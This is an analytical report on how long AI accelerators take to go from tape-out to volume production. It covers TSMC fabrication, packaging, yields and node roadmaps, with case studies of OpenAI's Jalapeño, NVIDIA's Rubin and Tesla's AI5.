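Some TSMC customers pay up to twice the normal price for expedited production, according to a JPMorgan analyst cited in Zuhair's *TSMC’s Chip Demand Is So Gigantic That Customers Are Willing to Pay*. At roughly $20,000 for an ordinary 3 nm wafer, doubling the price adds $500,000 to a lot of 25. This is small compared with the tens of millions of dollars a mask set costs, so expediting samples makes sense, but doubling the price of 10,000 production wafers would add $200 million. Even customers willing to pay may be refused, since Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years* reports that TSMC does not guarantee these expedited "hot lots".

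Hot lots delay other customers' wafers. Suppose a machine is busy 80% of the time, and the factory starts keeping it idle for 2% of the time to await urgent wafers. In the simple queueing model, the average time an ordinary lot spends there rises from 5 to about 5.6 times the processing time. A few hot lots therefore cause little harm, but if most lots were hot, none of them would gain much advantage.

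### Wafer test and packaging

When a wafer leaves the factory, test machines press fine needles onto the contacts of each die and record which dies work. A saw or laser then cuts the wafer apart. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* gives one to four weeks for these two steps.

Testing at this stage keeps good parts from being packaged with bad ones. If 80% of dies worked and a plant picked 12 at random for a package such as AMD's MI455X, all 12 would work only 7% of the time. If the dies were tested first and only 1% of those that passed were bad, the figure would rise to 89%. Memory makers have to test their HBM stacks for the same reason.

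In CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, the packaging plant bonds the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side onto an interposer, a thin base that carries fine wires between them. The plant makes many interposers on one wafer, cuts them apart after bonding, and mounts each on a larger substrate that connects it to a circuit board. The finished package then goes through final test. Epoch AI estimates that packaging and final test together take about eight weeks, with a range of six to ten.

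Larger packages use up capacity faster because fewer fit on each wafer. *台积电法说会*, 张's report on TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, quotes the chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying that TSMC now mass-produces packages five times the size of the largest single die, with very good yields. Each of these packages covers about 4,300 square millimetres, so a standard 300 mm wafer has room for at most 16, and fewer in practice because the wafer is round.

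Epoch AI also gives a lag of 8 to 14 weeks for logic dies, with 10 as the central value. Although its table labels this lag as fabrication, the method counts from the finished wafer to the shipped accelerator, which excludes the three or four months in the wafer factory. Adding 14 weeks of fabrication to the central 10-week lag gives 24 weeks, which fits Culpium's four to six months for fabrication and packaging together.

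### Bring-up and qualification

Engineers must test a new chip in stages. They check the power supply and clock before the memory, and the memory before a full AI model, so an early fault can keep them from finding others. When they suspect a wiring error, they can repair a few individual chips with a focused ion beam, which cuts wires or adds new ones. If a repaired chip works, they can order new masks with more confidence.

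Engineers also test whether the chip will last. In an accelerated ageing test, they run chips hotter than normal to make weak ones fail early. Wong and colleagues put the average length of this test at 72 to 168 hours, or up to 1,000 hours (about six weeks) for chips used in aerospace and cars. Other tests expose the package to humidity and repeated heating and cooling. Meanwhile, customers try early samples in their own systems and report problems.

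Companies rarely publish how long all this takes for an accelerator. Two to six months seems reasonable if nothing serious goes wrong, but that is an assumption.

### Full and metal-only respins

The cost of fixing a fault depends on which layers it affects. If only the connections between transistors are wrong, the company may need new masks for just a few metal layers, and spare gates already in the layout can supply any extra logic.

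A metal-only respin can also save factory time. The foundry builds the transistors before the wires, so it can set some wafers aside once their transistors are done. When the new masks arrive, it finishes those wafers instead of starting from bare silicon. If the transistor layers take half of the cycle, this halves the wait for corrected wafers.

If fixing a fault requires different transistors, or more of them than the spare gates can supply, the chip needs a full respin, and the factory starts again with bare wafers. A metal-only respin saves time in wafer fabrication but not in packaging, which takes about eight weeks either way.

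### A worked schedule

Here is a schedule for a hypothetical accelerator on N3 or N2. The company pays for priority on its first wafers but not its production wafers.

| Stage | Weeks | Running total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks for the first layers | 3 | 3 | assumption |
| First wafers, with priority | 10 | 13 | 14 weeks, less an assumed 4 |
| Wafer test and dicing | 2 | 15 | within Epoch AI's 1–4 |
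| Packaging and final test | 8 | 23 | Epoch AI |
| Bring-up and qualification | 12 | 35 | assumption |
| Production wafers | 14 | 49 | Patel, in PC Gamer |
| Test, dicing and packaging | 10 | 59 | Epoch AI |

The first production chips are ready 59 weeks after tape-out, a little over 13 months. If wafers took 17 weeks instead of 14, the total would be 65 weeks, because the three-week delay would occur twice.

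If bring-up reveals a fault that needs a full respin, the respin would add 37 weeks, assuming 6 weeks to correct the design, 3 for masks, 10 for new wafers, 10 for testing and packaging, and 8 for a second, shorter round of bring-up and qualification. A metal-only respin would add 29 weeks, assuming the correction takes 3 weeks and the wafers spend 5 in the factory.

The company can recover some of this time by starting production wafers before it has finished testing the samples. If it starts them once the samples have worked well for two weeks, the first batch is ready in week 49 instead of week 59. It could start even earlier, but it can't sell chips until it has qualified them in week 35. To have a batch ready by then, the factory must start production wafers by week 11, two weeks before the first sample wafers are finished.

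| Weeks from tape-out to first production chips | Production starts after testing ends | Production starts two weeks into testing | Production starts early enough to be ready when testing ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| No respin | 59 | 49 | 35 |
| One metal-only respin | 88 | 82 | 64 |
| One full respin | 96 | 90 | 72 |

In the two respin rows, "testing" means bring-up and qualification of the corrected chip. An early start saves ten weeks on the first version but only six on the corrected one, because the second round of testing is shorter.

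If a company starts 10,000 wafers early at $20,000 each, a serious design fault could leave it with $200 million of scrap. But Wong and colleagues write that even a three-month delay can cost billions of dollars. If reaching the market ten weeks sooner is worth $1 billion, the early start pays on average unless the chance of scrapping the wafers is above five in six. Only 5% of IC/ASIC participants in Siemens EDA's 2026 survey reported first-silicon success, but an early start would still pay where engineers could avoid scrapping the wafers by fixing the fault in firmware, or in the metal layers of wafers that the factory had not yet finished.

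Even a cautious company has to commit money before it has seen a working chip. Culpium reports that TSMC's customers must pay for capacity about six months before manufacturing starts. If production wafers start in week 35, payment is due around week 9, when the first samples are still in the factory. If they start early, in week 25, payment is due just before tape-out.

### From first shipments to volume

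After the first batch, output depends on yield, the share of dies or packages that work. In a simple model where defects land at random, the yield of a die is *e*^(−*DA*), where *D* is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre and *A* is the die's area. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a 1 cm² phone chip has a yield of 90% and an 8 cm² accelerator die has a yield of 45%. If the foundry halves the number of defects, the phone chip's yield rises to 95% and the accelerator die's to 67%, so each wafer supplies about 50% more working accelerator dies. Makers of large chips therefore gain most as a process matures. They also salvage many faulty dies by switching off the damaged units, and Wong and colleagues note that NVIDIA almost never sells a GPU with every unit enabled.

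Epoch AI puts typical die yields on advanced processes at 50 to 85%, with large dies toward the lower end. Futurum's *Rapidus' IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* reports that reaching a commercially acceptable yield takes about a year after tape-out on advanced processes, compared with three to six months on mature ones. If so, yields may still be rising when the first production chips ship. TSMC says N2 yields are improving faster than N3 yields did, which should help the first accelerators on N2.

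A packaging failure costs more than a die failure because the plant also discards the attached logic dies and HBM. Epoch AI estimates packaging yields of 95 to 99% for the older form of CoWoS, and somewhat lower yields for CoWoS-L, a newer form for packages with several large dies.

A company can ship only as many accelerators as its scarcest input allows. Suppose that in one month it has 10,000 logic wafers with 60 dies each, and that half of the dies work. At two dies per accelerator, it has enough for 150,000. It also has packaging capacity for 112,000 accelerators but HBM for only 90,000, so it can start packaging 90,000. At a 95% packaging yield, it ships 85,500. Raising the die yield to 80% would give it enough dies for 240,000 accelerators, but it would still ship 85,500.

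The scarcest component has changed from year to year. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon used 99% of the world's CoWoS capacity in the first quarter of 2025, then 83 to 86% for the rest of the year as TSMC expanded. HBM supply tightened, and the four companies' share of the HBM market rose from about 66% in 2024 to about 90% in 2025. They used only about 10% of advanced logic wafers in 2025, so wafer supply probably did not limit their production.

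By 2026 both wafers and packaging were in short supply. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* projects that AI chips will take 86% of N3 wafer output in 2027. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth. TSMC plans to increase its CoWoS packaging capacity by an average of 80% a year between 2022 and 2027, but it depends on suppliers for the packaging equipment. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reports that lead times for this equipment have stretched to eight months.

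Customers receive packaged chips months after TSMC begins what it calls volume production. In 2021 Wei said that N3 would enter mass production in the second half of 2022 but bring in revenue only in the first quarter of 2023, because the wafers would take that long to finish. TSMC thus counts volume production from when it starts the wafers. N2 entered volume production in late 2025 and made up 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Its share reached 8% in the third quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). Since TSMC's total sales also rose, N2 revenue roughly tripled in three months.

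The same delays apply each time a company wants to increase output. It must book capacity about six months ahead, and the extra wafers then need about 24 weeks to become finished accelerators. If demand at launch is twice what the company expected, it may take nearly a year to supply the additional chips.

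## New manufacturing processes and new factories

The schedule in the previous section assumes that the process already works and that a factory has machines free to run it. Both take longer to prepare than a chip does. On TSMC's July 2026 earnings call, Wei said that it now takes five to seven years to develop a process such as A14, the successor to N2, and then build and ramp up the capacity for it.

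### From research to volume production

Process engineers first choose a transistor structure, then work out a sequence of thousands of steps in which no step damages the layers below. To test the sequence, they make chips made up mostly of SRAM, a fast memory that uses the same kind of transistors as the logic. SRAM cells are identical and tightly packed, and each has an address, so engineers can tell from a faulty bit exactly where to look for a defect.

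A14 had reached this stage by July 2026. Wei reported close to 90% device performance, presumably relative to the target, and said that close to 90% of the 256-megabit SRAM arrays worked. That yield is less impressive than it sounds, because the arrays are tiny. At an assumed 40 megabits per square millimetre, each covers 0.064 square centimetres. The random-defect model from the previous section then gives

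*D* = −ln(0.9) ÷ 0.064 ≈ 1.6 defects per square centimetre

At that rate, about 20% of 1 cm² phone chips would work, and almost no 8 cm² accelerator dies would. Ordinary logic is less dense than SRAM and so less sensitive to defects, but TSMC still has to reduce defects a lot before it can make large dies on A14.

While the process is still changing, the foundry gives customers a process design kit, which contains the geometric rules, models of how the transistors behave, and files for the design software. Early versions let customers make test chips and plan their designs, but they have to redo work when the rules change. The industry considers a kit ready for real design work at version 0.9, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (2026). TSMC announced that version for A14 about two years before it plans to start volume production. By then,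 Cadence and Synopsys had tested their complete sets of tools by laying out an Arm processor core on A14.

The next stage is risk production, in which the foundry makes customers' chips before it has fully qualified the process, and the customers accept the risk of poor yields. SemiAnalysis noted in 2021 that this stage generally starts a year before volume production. For example, TSMC plans risk production of A14 for the second half of 2027 and volume production for the second half of 2028.

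### Longer gaps between nodes

Shilov wrote in 2022 that TSMC used to introduce a brand-new node every 18 to 24 months. The gap has since grown to about three years.

| Process | Start of volume production | Years after the previous generation |
|---|---|---|
| N7 | second quarter of 2018 | – |
| N5 | second quarter of 2020 | 2 |
| N3 | fourth quarter of 2022 | 2.5 |
| N2 | fourth quarter of 2025 | 3 |
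| A14 | second half of 2028 (planned) | about 3 |

Wei said in 2021 that N3 was running three to four months behind the pace of N5, because both the process and the customers' designs were complicated. Shilov also cites evidence that N3 had a narrow process window, meaning small manufacturing variations could push a chip outside its specification. TSMC then developed a more tolerant version, N3E.

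TSMC first discussed its N2 process publicly in August 2020. By April 2022, it was planning risk production for late 2024 and volume production for late 2025. It met the volume production date, more than five years after first mentioning the process. Forecasters can therefore put some trust in the dates TSMC gives for a major node several years ahead, but the dates for variants of a node can still change.

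### N2P, A16 and the plans to 2029

In October 2025, Wei said that two variants of N2, called N2P and A16, would enter volume production in the second half of 2026 (Jacobs, *TSMC's 2nm N2 process officially enters volume production*). N2P is slightly faster than N2. A16 adds backside power delivery, which moves the power wires to the back of the wafer. This leaves more room for signal wires on the front and gives current a shorter path to the transistors.

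TSMC appears to have met its target for N2P. MediaTek, which designs phone processors, launched one made on N2P in September 2026. It had completed the chip's tape-out by September 2025, according to TuttoAndroid's *MediaTek Dimensity 9600 Pro è il primo chip smartphone a 2nm* (2026). At that time, TSMC had not yet begun volume production of even ordinary N2. Engadget's *MediaTek is using TSMC's cutting edge 2nm process for its latest chip* reports that Qualcomm was expected to follow with its own N2P chip a week after MediaTek's launch.

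Sources conflict on whether A16 is due in 2026 or 2027. In April 2026, TSMC moved it to 2027 on its roadmap, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president at TSMC, said the change was meant to align timelines and was not a technical slip, according to *TSMC Unveils Semiconductor Roadmap Through 2029 With A12, A13, and N2U Nodes*. In August, International Business Times' *TSMC Completes 1.6nm A16 Chip Process, Widening Technology Gap With Rival Samsung* (2026) relayed a Taiwanese newspaper's report that TSMC had finished developing A16 and would start mass production in the fourth quarter of 2026. Wei did not mention A16 in his prepared remarks in October. In November, *Backside Power Delivery, Explained* (Sean, 2026) still described it as a 2026 target that had yet to bring in revenue.

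The disagreement makes little difference to customers. If TSMC starts A16 wafers in December 2026, it will finish them in the spring of 2027, and packaging a large accelerator takes another couple of months. VnEconomy's *TSMC sẵn sàng sản xuất chip A16 từ cuối năm nay* (2026) predicts products in 2027 or 2028.

| Process | Planned volume production | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| A16 | late 2026 or 2027 | N2P with backside power |
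| N2U | 2028 | refinement of N2 |
| A14 | second half of 2028 | new generation of transistors |
| A13 | second half of 2029 | A14 shrunk by 3% in each direction |
| A12 | 2029 | A14 with backside power |

A13's 3% linear shrink reduces a chip's area by about 6% (0.97² ≈ 0.94), and customers can reuse their A14 designs. TSMC now plans a new process for consumer electronics every year and one for high-performance computing every two years, according to *TSMC maps dual-track roadmap to 2029 with A12, A13 and N2U* (van Gerven, 2026). Accelerator designers who want backside power will therefore have A16 and then A12. Wei said in October that some accelerators may use backside power, but that phones have different needs (聯合新聞網, *台積魏哲家：A14客戶參與比2奈米更活躍*).

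None of these processes uses High-NA EUV, a newer kind of lithography machine that prints finer patterns. According to 张, Wei said TSMC would adopt it in 2030, when he expects it to be mature and cheap enough for mass production.

### Intel and Samsung

Intel was the first to reach volume production with backside power, on its 18A process. In 2022 it planned to introduce the technology in 2024 on a process called 20A, but it later dropped 20A and went straight to 18A. Intel's main 18A factory can process about 40,000 wafers a month at full output, according to estimates cited by Tom's Hardware. That is less than half of what TSMC expects from N2 by the end of N2's first year.

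Samsung had its own 2 nm chip in Galaxy S26 phones in early 2026, months before Apple announced the first iPhones with 2 nm chips from TSMC. Process names are only labels, so the shared "2 nm" name does not mean the two processes are equivalent. Samsung has since postponed its 1.4 nm process from 2027 to 2029, a year after TSMC's date for A14. Analysts cited by International Business Times think Samsung chose to improve yields and capacity at 2 nm first.

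### From the laboratory to the factory

N2 is TSMC's first process with gate-all-around transistors, and the history of these transistors shows how long a new structure can take to reach volume production. A transistor's gate switches the current in a silicon channel on or off. In older, flat transistors, the gate acted on the channel only from above, and more current leaked underneath as engineers shortened the channel. To reduce this leakage, they made the channel a vertical fin with the gate on three sides. In a gate-all-around transistor, the channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets, and the gate surrounds each one.

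In 1988, researchers at Toshiba presented a transistor whose gate surrounds a silicon pillar. In 2017, IBM, Samsung and GlobalFoundries demonstrated the version manufacturers now use, which replaces the pillar with stacked sheets. Samsung began producing chips with these transistors in 2022, and TSMC in 2025. The basic idea took 34 years to reach production, but the stacked-sheet version took five years at Samsung and eight at TSMC. Fin-shaped transistors took 22 years, from a Hitachi device in 1989 to Intel's 22 nm chips in 2011.

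The longer figures overstate the time the engineering needed. Flat transistors kept improving through the 1990s, so companies had little reason to pay for a structure that was harder to make. A better guide is the five to eight years between a demonstration of something close to the final design and volume production. On that basis, a structure that researchers first demonstrate in 2027 would reach volume production between 2032 and 2035.

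### How long a factory takes to build

In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. Shilov divides the two to three years of construction into a year or slightly more for the building and over a year for installing the equipment. TSMC's second Arizona factory fits Shilov's estimate. The building was complete by April 2026, and volume production is due to begin in the third quarter of 2027, at least 14 months later.

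Construction has been slower in the United States than in Taiwan. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared factories built around the world between 1990 and 2020. The average time from the start of construction to production was 654 days in Taiwan and 736 in the United States. For American factories built in the 2010s, it was 918 days.

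TSMC took about a year longer to get its first Arizona factory into production than its N5 factory in Tainan. It broke ground on the Tainan factory in January 2018 and started volume production in the second quarter of 2020, a little over two years later. The Arizona factory took about three and a half years, from April 2021 to the fourth quarter of 2024, even though TSMC was already making the same generation of chips in Taiwan. It was TSMC's first factory on that site, with a new workforce and new suppliers, so later ones may go faster.

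TSMC prioritizes its newest node when it allocates land in Taiwan, because production engineers need to work closely with the research teams there. Its Arizona site therefore gets each node later. The site now makes N4 chips, and Tom's Hardware expects it to make N2 chips later this decade.

Converting an existing factory is quicker than building one. N3 can reuse 85 to 90% of the machines that make N5 chips, so TSMC is switching some of its N5 lines in Tainan to N3. It also announced in October 2026 that it would build another N3 factory in Tainan, with volume production starting in the first half of 2028. That is at most 20 months after the announcement, less than Wei's minimum of two years, so TSMC had probably already done some of the preparation.

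### N2 at five factory phases

TSMC divides its large sites into phases, each roughly equivalent to a separate factory. It planned to start N2 production in five phases within the first year, two in Hsinchu and three in Kaohsiung. Tom's Hardware calls this unprecedented, as N3 reportedly started in two or three.

With five phases running, a contaminated machine or an earthquake is less likely to stop all N2 production. Engineers also see more defects sooner, and they can apply a fix everywhere because a central system keeps recipes and machine settings the same. TSMC says transferring N2 from development to the factories took 20% less time than transferring N3.

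TSMC expects first-year capacity for N2 to be 45% higher than for the first version of N3. Tom's Hardware puts N3 capacity at about 60,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, which implies almost 90,000 for N2 at the end of 2026. Comptoir Hardware's *TSMC muscle encore sa production de puces en 2 nm* (2026) cites a Taiwanese report of a higher target of 120,000 a month, up from about 20,000 in late July.

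These figures can be roughly checked against TSMC's revenue, which was $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If 84% of that came from wafers, as in 2025, N2's 8% share of wafer revenue was about $3.1 billion. At an assumed $30,000 per wafer, TSMC shipped about 35,000 N2 wafers a month. Shipments would have to more than triple to reach 120,000 a month by December. TSMC could start that many wafers a month by then, but most would not leave the factory until the spring.

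TSMC plans to increase its capacity for N2 and A16 by 70% a year through 2028. At that rate, capacity would grow from 90,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to about 150,000 at the end of 2027 and 260,000 at the end of 2028. Demand is also growing quickly. By July 2026, customers had taped out four times as many N2 designs as they had 3 nm designs at the same stage, according to *TSMC says 2nm has four times as many tape-outs as 3nm* (Wang, 2026).

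### Choosing a node

Designers often skip the first version of a process. SemiAnalysis wrote in 2021 that hardly anyone except Apple used plain N5, because most customers waited for an improved version. In 2026 Apple again took the first version, N2, while MediaTek chose N2P. MacRumors' *Apple Seemingly Avoiding Latest Chip Tech for New iPhones and Macs* (2026) explains that N2P is only about 5% faster than N2 at the same power, costs more and would probably enter production too late for Apple's autumn products. MediaTek still managed an autumn launch with N2P, but Apple probably needs far more chips on the first day of sales.

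A new process's higher defect density reduces yield more for accelerators than for phone chips, because accelerator dies are larger. If a new process has 0.2 defects per square centimetre and an older one has 0.1, a company making 1 cm² phone chips would need about 11% more wafers on the new process to get the same number of working chips. For an 8 cm² accelerator die, it would need 2.2 times as many, because the yield falls from 45% to 20%. This is one reason TSMC has usually started new nodes with phone chips, although N2 began with both kinds. Splitting the accelerator into four 2 cm² dies and testing them before packaging would reduce the extra wafers needed to about 22%.

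A company that delays a nearly finished N2 chip by two years to move it to A14 would have to repeat the physical design and would fall further behind its competitors. TSMC promises that A14 will use 25 to 30% less power than N2 at the same speed, which means 1.33 to 1.43 times as much computation per joule. Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by 40% a year, so the market would make a similar gain in about half the time.

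A team that is only starting its design may not have to wait for A14. If it begins architecture work in December 2026 and needs 20 to 28 months to reach tape-out, it will finish between August 2028 and April 2029, about when A14 enters volume production. It could choose A14 and accept yields that are still improving, or choose N2P, which will have been in volume production for at least two years by then. It could also use A14 only for the dies that do most of the arithmetic and an older process for the rest. It has to decide before detailed design begins, more than a year before anyone knows how well A14 yields in volume.

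## How long recent AI chips took

Based on the figures so far, a new accelerator takes 20 to 28 months from the start of architecture work to tape-out, then a little over 13 months to reach the first production chips. Recent projects provide a partial check on both numbers, because companies publish only some of the dates. The table counts months from tape-out, so −16 means 16 months before it.

| Chip | Team or design start | Tape-out | First silicon | First deployment | Volume |
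|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Jalapeño | mid-2024 (−16) | November 2025 | about May 2026 (+6) | end of 2026, planned (+13) | late 2027, planned (+24) |
| NVIDIA Rubin | not public | June 2025, and again in October | by January 2026 (+7) | August 2026 (+14) | August to October 2026 (+14 to +16) |
| Tesla AI5, TSMC version | before June 2024 (−22 or earlier) | April 2026 | by November 2026 (+7) | about April 2027, planned (+12) | mid-2027, planned (+14) |
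| Google's first TPU | 2013 | not public | not public | 2015, 15 months after the start | not public |

Rubin's months run from June, a date that comes from an analyst. Counted from October, its first deployment came after 10 months.

The three recent chips took, or should take, 10 to 14 months from tape-out to first deployment. That range is narrow given how different the companies are: an established GPU maker, a car company and a newcomer to chip design. The worked schedule without a respin, at 59 weeks (13.6 months), also falls within it. Two of the three deployment dates are still plans, so the range could widen. The companies differ more in how long they spent on design and in how soon after first deployment they expect large volumes.

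### Jalapeño's nine months

Jalapeño is OpenAI's first chip, built for inference, which means running trained models. It took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, according to the body of the press release that announced it in June (OpenAI, 2026). The summary at the top of the release gives nine months "from design to production", which doesn't fit the other dates, because the chip was still going through production qualification in August, according to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026).

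Even the nine months to tape-out depends on the starting point. IEEE ComSoc's *Reuters & Bloomberg* (2024) relays press reports from October 2024 that OpenAI had been planning a chip for around a year and had a team of about 20, led by engineers who had built TPUs at Google. SemiAnalysis's *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) counts about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. OpenAI's slides at the Hot Chips conference date the architecture concept to late 2024. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) counts the nine months from the first RTL code, which would have been around February 2025.

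The right comparison for the nine months is therefore the 14 to 16 months that a typical project takes from RTL to tape-out, which is five to seven months longer. OpenAI took 16 months from mid-2024, compared with a normal 20 to 28.

OpenAI may also have changed its plans. TechNode's *OpenAI's first AI chip to tape out at TSMC in first half* (2025) cites a February 2025 Reuters report that OpenAI expected to tape out a training-focused chip by mid-2025. Reuters' sources may have described the chip wrongly, since they had called it an inference chip four months earlier. If the February description was right, OpenAI either dropped that design or reworked it. What it learned would have helped with Jalapeño, but Jalapeño's nine months would not include the time spent on the earlier design.

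### Jalapeño after tape-out

By late August 2026, OpenAI had spent three months testing real chips, according to Shan and colleagues. The chips therefore arrived in about May, six months after tape-out, which is close to the 23 weeks in the worked schedule. ServeTheHome, reporting on the slides, says OpenAI's Codex software was running in early 2026. If so, the chips would have arrived earlier, unless the software first ran in simulation. By June, the sample chips were running a language model at their target clock speed and power.

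OpenAI obtained its August benchmark results on A0, the first silicon. By then it already had a B0 stepping in the factory, with about 25% better performance per watt and better tools for tracing what the chip is doing. Shan and colleagues describe B0 as an optimisation and mention no fault that forced it. If TSMC started the B0 wafers in early August and the respin takes as long as in the worked schedule, OpenAI would finish qualifying B0 in mid-February 2027. Any chips it deploys in 2026 will probably be A0 parts or early B0 samples.

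By early December 2026, OpenAI had not announced that Jalapeño was serving customers. In August it planned to begin deployment by the end of the year, and Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reported that it expected only a limited number of systems in 2026. In late October, The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to buy Google’s chips as part of its AI build-out* (2026) still described OpenAI's use of its own chips as a plan. On 1 December the company was negotiating to install about 300 megawatts of Jalapeño chips in a data centre it would lease from SB Energy, according to CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips*. SB Energy was still discussing loans to build out the site.

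A Jalapeño system of 128 chips occupies two racks and draws roughly 160 kilowatts, so 300 megawatts would power about 240,000 chips, not counting power for cooling. OpenAI will not have that many soon. Shan and colleagues expect production to ramp gradually through 2027, with most of the output at the end of the year. The end of 2027 is about 40 months after the first hiring and about 33 months after the first RTL, and the latter span is nearly four times the publicized nine months.

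### What AI contributed to Jalapeño

OpenAI says its own models helped speed up the project by exploring ways to implement circuits and shortening the loop of designing, measuring and verifying. Its president, Greg Brockman, told CNBC that how much the models compressed the schedule "was very surprising to us", according to All About Circuits. But OpenAI has not published an estimate of how long the project would have taken without them.

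The project had other advantages. The team leaders had designed accelerators before, and OpenAI spent heavily. The team had no old software to support, and used N3P, a refined version of a process that TSMC had run in volume since 2022. One large die does the arithmetic, and a smaller die handles connections to other chips. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* reports that OpenAI did the core design while Broadcom supplied expertise in connectivity and other areas. Broadcom also reuses a lot of logic from one customer's chip to the next, which Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* suggests is a second reason for the short schedule.

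The most precise figures on AI's contribution are for silicon area. Shan and colleagues report OpenAI's claim that AI assistance cut the area of the vector unit, which applies one operation to many numbers at once, by 8% and that of the matrix unit by 10%. In November 2026, OpenAI put these reductions at 13% and 10%. The later figures cover only standard cells, the ready-made logic gates, which may explain the difference. In one case, a redesigned multiplier used about 15% less cell area and produced its result in one clock cycle instead of two.

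These savings let OpenAI fit more computing into the chip. If matrix units filled 30% of the die, for example, shrinking them by 10% would free 3% of it. But saving area does not necessarily shorten development. A team that uses AI to search for smaller circuits may tape out on the same day as before, with a better chip. OpenAI gave a similar account in August, saying that AI let it fit in more computing performance "on schedule".

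The Hot Chips talk included better evidence about development time. According to ServeTheHome, the team made major changes up to the day it froze the RTL. Late changes normally force engineers to repeat weeks of verification, so the team must have been able to check these changes quickly.

OpenAI also reports that its models achieved "roughly a year of progress" on parts of AMD's flagship GPU in less than five months, with improvements of up to 14% in power, performance and area. AMD has already sent some of the changes to the factory. If the comparison is fair, the models made that work at least 2.4 times as fast. However, the work consisted of improving existing blocks, and AMD has not said that the GPU will tape out any earlier.

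OpenAI's second-generation chip was deep in development by August 2026. If OpenAI counts from the same starting point as it did for Jalapeño, the new chip's schedule will be easier to interpret than Jalapeño's because the team, the partner and the basic architecture are already in place.

### Rubin's head start in volume

Rubin has two reported tape-out dates. NVIDIA's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in August 2025 that the platform's chips were already in the factory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out*. Shan and colleagues give October. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Denies Rubin Delay as AMD MI450 Spurs Redesign Speculation* (2025) cites analysts at Fubon Research who dated the first tape-out to June and expected a second in late September or October. Fubon took the second as a sign of a redesign and a delay, which NVIDIA denied. October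 may instead be when NVIDIA completed the package design, since Shan and colleagues refer to a "CoWoS tape out".

Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Rubin Chips Are on Track, Demand Is Strong* (2026) reports that NVIDIA chief executive Jensen Huang said in January 2026 that all six chips of the Rubin platform had come back from manufacturing. Three months is too short to fabricate, test and package chips, so the GPUs probably came from the earlier tape-out.

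Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* reports that NVIDIA shipped the first Vera Rubin racks for revenue in August 2026 and that Microsoft was the first to deploy them. Ordinary production wafers take about 24 weeks to become finished accelerators, so the GPUs in those racks must have entered the factory by about early March, or earlier if assembling the racks took several weeks. TrendForce relays a forecast from Taiwan that NVIDIA would complete the final design only in March, so NVIDIA seems to have started production before it finished testing.

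Rubin shipped in volume almost at once. Its first quarter of production shipments, which ended on 25 October, brought in nearly $20 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Large cloud customers got the systems working in about a month, half the time they had needed for the previous platform.

Jalapeño taped out only a month after Rubin's October date but should reach volume about a year later. The gap is partly because OpenAI decided to make a B0 stepping and partly because it had to build and qualify its first data-centre system. NVIDIA had also committed by late April 2026, months before the first Rubin racks shipped, to buying $119 billion of components and manufacturing capacity.

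### Tesla's AI5 and AI6

Tesla's AI5, a chip for its cars and robots, is far behind its announced schedule. Electrek's *Tesla taped out AI5 chip, Musk says* (2026) lists Elon Musk's statements about its progress. In June 2024 he said the chip would be in cars in the second half of 2025. He called the design finished in July 2025 and "almost done" in January 2026, then announced the tape-out on 15 April 2026. In July 2025 he may have meant that only the architecture or the RTL was finished, since the remaining verification and layout could plausibly take nine months.

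The April date is uncertain because Musk showed a sample module with memory chips that same week. No factory could have made the module's processor from a layout Tesla had just delivered, so either the module was a mock-up or the tape-out took place months before the announcement.

Tesla's AI5 avoids the most crowded stage of packaging because it uses ordinary memory chips instead of HBM and sits beside them on an organic base. Its die is also only about half the maximum size. But Tesla chose to make the chip at both TSMC and Samsung, so it has to do the physical design twice, because each foundry has its own geometric rules and cell libraries. The Samsung version taped out several months after the TSMC one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry*.

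Teslarati's *Tesla eyes AI5 chip as exclusive Optimus trait, not needed for self-driving* (2026) reports that AI5 was in pilot production by November 2026, with larger volumes due in 2027. Musk said that month that the chip would go into Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, and that cars would keep the current chip. 胡's *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (2026) reports that the robot is due to get AI5 around April 2027. A forecaster could have rejected the original promise of deployment in the second half of 2025 without inside knowledge, because it would have required a tape-out by early 2025 at the latest, and Tesla announced none.

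Electrek reports that low yields on Samsung's 2 nm process delayed the next chip, AI6, by about six months, to the fourth quarter of 2027 at the earliest. Faster design would not have prevented that delay.

### Google's first TPU and Microsoft's Maia

Google built its first TPU quickly, long before language models could write RTL. Norman Jouppi and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they had designed, verified, built and deployed it in 15 months, while Google was still hiring the team. The first silicon was good enough to ship without new masks.

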